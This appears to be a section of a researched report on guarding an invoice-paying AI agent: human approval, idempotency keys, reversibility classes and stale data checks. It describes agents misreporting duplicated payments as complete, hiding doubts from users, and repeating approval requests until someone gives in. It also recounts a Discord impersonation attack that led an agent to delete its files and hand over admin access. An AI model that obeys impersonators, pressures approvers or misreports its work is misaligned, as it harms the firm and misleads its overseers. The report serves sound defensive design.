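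A person who reviews in the usual way adds almost nothing, though. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The case for human approval therefore depends on giving the reviewer few requests, the relevant facts and responsibility for the result. It is reasonable to think a reviewer would do better under those conditions, but none of these studies tested it.

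The reviewer should be someone who can tell whether the action is right. The bookkeeper can judge a price difference, while the owner may want to approve each new supplier. The firm shouldn't rely on approval for the largest risks. The assistant has no credential for payments above 500 euros, so it can't make one even if someone approves it by mistake.

The approval must also reach the host by a route that the agent and outsiders can't use. Kodathala and colleagues cite a test in which someone changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed this person's instructions, deleting its own memory and files and handing over administrative access. A "yes" in the assistant's chat or mailbox therefore shouldn't release a payment. The bookkeeper should approve it by signing in to a separate page or by using a phone that the assistant can't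 read.

An agent under an attacker's influence can also repeat a request for approval until someone gives in. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in seven toolkits, and none of them limited the number of requests in a run. Their own design allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. Repeated requests still succeeded about half the time against a simulated approver who sometimes made mistakes, so these limits reduce the risk but don't remove it.

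If nobody answers, the host should treat the silence as a refusal. The invoice then waits until the bookkeeper returns, or goes to a named deputy if it is urgent.

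## Making actions safe to retry or undo

An authorised payment can still go wrong partway through. Suppose the assistant asks the bank's tool server to pay the timber merchant 312 euros for order 1043, and the server doesn't respond. After 30 seconds the host returns a timeout error to the model, and nobody at the firm knows whether the money has left. Permission for a payment should therefore depend not only on the payee and the amount, but also on whether the firm can find out what happened, repeat the request safely or get the money back.

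### A payment that times out

The error looks the same whether the bank never made the payment, made it and lost the reply, or is still processing it.

| What happened | If the assistant retries | If it does nothing | If it asks for a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank never paid | The merchant gets 312 euros | The merchant goes unpaid | The merchant may "return" money it never received |
| The bank paid and the reply got lost | The merchant gets 624 euros | The merchant gets 312 euros | The invoice is unpaid again |
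| The bank is still processing | The merchant gets 624 euros | The merchant gets 312 euros | The merchant may refund money that hasn't arrived |

No response is right in every row. Asking for a refund looks cautious, but it is also a guess about whether the payment happened.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 12 business tasks, with and without a lost reply. When no reply was lost, the models completed 83.5% of runs. When the researchers repeated those successful runs with a lost reply, the models recovered in only 46.7% of them. Agents that simply retried caused a duplicate in 53.3% of runs.

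Stronger models usually check whether an action went through before they retry it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on similar faults in simulated services. When a reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action only 0.5% of the time. But when the first request was still in progress, they duplicated it 56% of the time, typically because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again.

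Li proves that an agent that must retry failed payments can't rule out paying twice just by checking the bank statement first. Suppose the agent always pays again within ten minutes if the first payment never happened. If the first payment is slow and goes through after 11 minutes, the statement looks the same for the first ten minutes as if the payment had never happened, so the agent pays twice. Waiting longer helps only if the bank guarantees a maximum delay. In a simulation with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited up to an hour before checking got 84% of episodes exactly right and took 50 minutes per episode on average.

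### One number for each payment

The usual remedy is a unique operation number, which programmers call an idempotency key:

1. Before the first attempt, the host creates a number for this payment and stores it with the invoice.
2. The host sends the number with the request.
3. The bank records the number and, once it knows the result, stores that too.
4. If another request arrives with the same number, the bank returns the original result and doesn't pay again.

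Retrying is now the right choice in all three rows of the table. When Li made every simulated service accept these numbers, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused a slow request's original number caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the number off the first request or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

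The host should therefore manage the number, and the model doesn't need to see it. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) showed models the correct key alongside an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt described the invalid one as a "candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt described it as an "alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose correctly, but a firm has no reason to leave this choice to a model.

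The host also has to keep the number the same across retries. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent, the action, its details and the current time period, so a retry in the next period gets a new number and is no longer protected. The host can avoid this by storing one number with each invoice and reusing it for every retry.

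Services don't keep these numbers forever. *Idempotent requests*, a documentation page from the payment company Stripe, says that Stripe rejects a repeated key if the details have changed, but may delete keys once they are 24 hours old. A request that reuses a deleted key counts as new. If a payment times out on Friday afternoon and the bookkeeper retries it on Monday with the same key, the firm may pay twice. Adyen, another payment company, also lets customers retry with the same key after a timeout.

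Some services ignore the number. Only three of the 12 services in the test by Sah and colleagues used it to prevent duplicates. Those three produced no duplicates, but the duplicate rate across all 12 fell only from 53.3% to 45.4%.

Without a working number, the firm needs proof that the first attempt failed and can't go through later. Liu and colleagues point out that a search that finds no payment doesn't prove this. The bank would have to offer a status query that distinguishes "failed" from "still processing". Until the firm has that proof, it should not retry the payment.

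The assistant's report is little help in finding mistakes. Li's agents reported that the task was complete in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something. The firm should compare its invoices with the bank statement instead.

### Eight ways a workflow can fail

Trofimov and Novikov describe eight ways a series of tool calls can leave the outside world in the wrong state, even if each call works exactly as specified. They group these failures by cause.

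| Cause | Failure | Example | What the tools must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown outcome | Duplicated effect | A retry pays an invoice twice | An operation number |
| Unknown outcome | Missing effect | The agent assumes a payment went through and closes the order | A status query |
| Unknown outcome | Orphaned compensation | The agent requests a refund of a payment that never happened | A status query, or a refund tool that checks first |
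| Abandoned work | Leftover effect | The user cancels a trip but still owns a non-refundable ticket | A hold that expires, or a compensating action |
| Abandoned work | Premature effect | An offer letter goes out and a manager then refuses approval | A preview, or a hold that expires |
| Abandoned work | Contaminated work | Invitations name a room whose reservation another part of the task cancels | Identifiers that show which actions depend on the reservation |
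| Other parties | Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible versions of a file | Something that puts the changes in order |
| Other parties | Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the firm then withdraws | Control over who sees the offer, and when |

The first three failures happen when an agent guesses whether a call worked and then retries it, carries on as if it had succeeded, or tries to reverse it. A compensating action offsets an earlier one, as a refund does for a payment. If the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through, requesting a refund is safe only if the tool itself checks whether there is anything to refund.

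Abandoned work causes trouble when an agent makes a commitment before it knows whether the whole plan will succeed. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a travel budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the agent 100 euros over budget. It cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. If the airline and hotel had offered quotes, the agent could have added up the prices before booking anything. Holds that expire would also have worked, and unlike bookings that must be cancelled, they lapse even if the agent crashes.

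A host can't make two independent services commit at the same moment. If it crashes after booking a flight but before booking a hotel, the user has a flight and nowhere to stay. To prevent this, both services would have to let the host prepare each booking and then confirm them together.

Other people's reactions are even harder to control. Suppose the assistant mistakenly emails the timber merchant to accept a higher price for boards cut to size, and the merchant cuts them before a correction arrives an hour later. The correction can withdraw the firm's acceptance, but it can't undo the cutting or recover the merchant's time. If the merchant also uses an agent, that agent may respond within seconds. The firm can prevent reactions to a mistaken message only by holding the message until somebody is sure of it. Even that has limits in a negotiation, because the firm can't learn how a supplier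 will react to an offer without sending one.

Trofimov and Novikov derived their catalogue by reasoning about what can go wrong, and they didn't measure how often each failure happens. The catalogue is still useful as a checklist for choosing tools. The Model Context Protocol's hints can't supply these features, since even the hint that marks a tool as safe to repeat doesn't provide an operation number. In November 2025 the protocol added an experimental feature that gives the client a handle for checking on a long-running task. This helps when the outcome is unknown, unless the reply containing the handle is lost.

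### Classes of reversibility

Several researchers have proposed labelling actions by how fully they can be undone. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into those that change nothing and those that are reversible, compensable or irreversible. They conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility", because an agent can't unsend an email, however well it plans.

The researchers tested this by changing the user's instructions partway through simulated tasks. Their method keeps the agent's work up to the first action that conflicts with the new instructions, and redoes the rest. Its results were about as good as those from starting again, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps. But they had labelled the simulated tools themselves, so the test doesn't show that anyone can label real tools correctly.

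Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes and suggest a permission for each.

| Class | Recovery | Suggested permission | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing to undo | Act freely | Look up an order |
| R1 | Exact restoration | Act, then notify | Edit a private file after saving a copy |
| R2 | An acceptable substitute at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Make a booking with a fixed cancellation fee |
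| R3 | Needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Change who can open a mailbox |
| R4 | None | Never act alone | Send private prices to a supplier |

For R1, somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without help, and outsiders must not have seen the change or acted on it.

Restoring an exact copy of an earlier version can erase work done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit on behalf of someone else, and then restored the original copy. This erased the later edit in all eight trials. Merging the versions kept the later edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they overlapped. An undo tool should therefore check whether anything has changed since the agent's action.

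The labels are less certain. The project has classified 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the original label and 67 were stricter. This suggests that many labels depend on unstated assumptions, such as whether a notification counts as disclosure, though the review wasn't an independent test.

The classes also didn't reduce interruptions. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs, their system would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that separates reading from writing. In 29 recorded attacks, their system stopped all the harmful actions, while the simple rule stopped 18. The whole difference came from their system treating web requests as a possible way to leak data.

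### Scores instead of classes

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give each action a score from 0 to 1. Someone first records which tools can reverse or offset which others, with a confidence w in each entry. An exact reversal scores w if any conditions on it hold. A compensating action scores less:

score = w × (1 − loss)

An irreversible action scores 0. When several steps are necessary, the system uses the lowest score, and it refuses anything below 0.80. Suppose w is 0.95 for cancelling a booking. If the fee counts as a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.855 and the agent may book, but a loss of 0.2 lowers the score to 0.76 and the system refuses the booking.

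Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry. Most of the larger gains were for weaker models on airline tasks, while the two strongest models did worse on both airline and shop tasks. The test measured whether agents completed their tasks and followed the simulation's rules, but not how much harm the refusals prevented, which is what a firm would most want to know.

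A class or a score can also go out of date during the day. The firm can delete a payment from its own queue at no cost until five o'clock, when the queue goes to the bank. For a short time after that, the bank might cancel the payment for a fee. Once the merchant has the money, the firm needs the merchant's consent to get it back. Waghmare and Sufi's records can include time limits, and POLAR can check some conditions before it gives a score, but neither can determine in advance whether the merchant will agree.

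Reversibility also doesn't measure how likely or serious a mistake is. Classing every payment as R4 would send the bookkeeper all 40 invoices a month instead of six. Hiding every unread message in the mailbox is reversible, but if an agent did it, the firm could miss a legal deadline before anyone undid the change.

### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. The company had its model Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents, using the context surrounding each call. Sending an email to a customer, for example, counted as irreversible.

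The figure is a rough guide. Privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying data by hand, and Claude couldn't always tell a real action from a test. Almost half the calls came from software engineering, where agents often make many small edits to the same files. The sample also covers only Anthropic's models, in late 2025 and early 2026.

Even if the estimate is right, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 calls. At that rate, an agent that made 500 calls a day would take four irreversible actions daily. The rate also varies widely between jobs. If the invoice assistant handles an invoice with one search, one attachment, one lookup, one payment and one reply, then two of its five calls, or 40%, are hard or impossible to undo. The number of irreversible actions is also a poor measure of the damage, since a single call deleted PocketOS's database.

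### When the facts change before the action

An action can also be wrong because the agent relied on something that is no longer true. Suppose the assistant looks up order 1043 and finds it open. While the model is processing this result, the bookkeeper marks the order as disputed, and the assistant then pays it based on the old status.

An agent may read something in one step and rely on it in the next, after it has changed. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how it affects agents. Browser agents are especially exposed. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a model can take several seconds or longer to choose its next click, and the page may change in the meantime. Checking the page again just before the click reduces the risk but leaves a short gap in which the page can change.

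A database can close the gap between checking a record and writing to it by doing both in one step. The simplest method is to give each record a version number and refuse the write if the number has changed since the agent read it. This also refuses the write after a harmless change, such as a colleague correcting a typing error in the order's notes. The alternative is to check only the facts that matter, for example that the order is open, undisputed and still priced at 312 euros.

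In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on 16 kinds of computer administration task. They changed a record just before the agent's write. Some changes made the action unsafe, and others didn't matter.

| Check | Unsafe writes allowed | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% of all trials | Not applicable |
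| Record's version number, at the moment of writing | None | 80% |
| Specific conditions, at the moment of writing | None | None |

Checking specific conditions was clearly better, but it works only for conditions someone has listed. When the researchers added five hazards outside the list, all five got through. The host must also keep its own record of the version number. When the researchers used the number the model supplied instead, unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions, because some models supplied the wrong one.

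The firm's database and the bank are separate systems, so no single step can cover both. The host can check the conditions and mark the order "being paid" in one database step, and the database can block other changes to the order until the bank replies. If the bookkeeper tries to dispute the order during those seconds, they will see a message that a payment is already under way.

### When the agent sees only some of the records

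Even a current search result can mislead an agent by leaving something out. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to carry out requests such as cancelling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". In the important cases, two reservations matched and nothing in the request showed which one the user meant. The researchers varied what the search returned and counted how often the agent went ahead without asking. They tested 36 older models and three of the newest (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra) on 16 such requests.

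| What the search returned | Older models that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation and a note that others might match | 79% | 3% to 14% |
| One reservation and no sign of another | 79% | 93% to 100% |

The older models acted 80% of the time when only one reservation existed, so a note that others might match had almost no effect on them. The newest models looked up the second reservation whenever they were given a count. No model can act on a record when nothing indicates that it exists, so the last row reflects a fault in the search tool.

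Agents more easily caught a user's false statement about the record they were asked to act on. In another set of tasks, the user requested an action such as deleting a folder and said the folder was empty, but the search showed that it contained one item. The older models that reliably acted on truly empty records went ahead 28% of the time, compared with 67% without the user's statement. The statement seems to have given them something specific to check.

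Zhao and colleagues also gave 13 older models a tool to restore the record. Models that had been cautious became more willing to act, but 11 of the 12 that acted told the user about the doubt in no more than half of the cases where they did so. Without that warning, users may not know there is anything to undo, which makes the tool much less useful.

To see what harm this could cause, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. The shop's original search returned only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, 13 older models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth of conversations, on a smaller set of tasks.

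Having the search return both customers cut these mistakes to about 4%, but in 30% of conversations the agent revealed the other customer's details. The best method was to have the search ask for a street address and return an account only if the address matched. That prevented both problems, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, about the same as when there was only one such customer. The simulated customers always knew their address and told the truth. A real shop would also need proof of identity, since a fraudster may know someone's address.

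Of the MCP and toolkit search tools in the researchers' sample that limit their results, about two in five didn't indicate that they had left anything out. The invoice firm's lookup avoids this problem because it accepts only an order number. If the timber merchant has two open orders for 312 euros and the invoice doesn't show which one it is for, the host should send the invoice to the bookkeeper.

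### Matching permissions to recovery

An agent can have wide permission to prepare work that nobody outside the firm has seen, because a mistake at that stage does little harm. It needs tighter limits on making the work final. For the invoice assistant, preparing a payment or message should be a separate step from releasing it.

| Action | If it goes wrong halfway | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | Nothing has left the firm | Runs freely |
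| Add a payment to the five o'clock queue | The firm can delete it until five | Runs within the spending limits |
| Release a payment with an operation number | A retry is safe, but the money is hard to get back | Runs only if the account, the price and the order's status still match the firm's records |
| Release a payment without an operation number | A retry may pay twice | One attempt, then the bookkeeper checks with the bank |
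| Accept a new price by email | The supplier may already have acted on it | Bookkeeper decides |

The queue gives the bookkeeper several hours to catch a mistake and causes the firm almost no trouble, since few suppliers mind waiting until the end of the day.

An administrator can test the riskiest step by sending a one-cent payment to another of the firm's accounts and cutting the connection before the bank's reply arrives. The assistant should then recover without help, and the bank statement should show exactly one payment.
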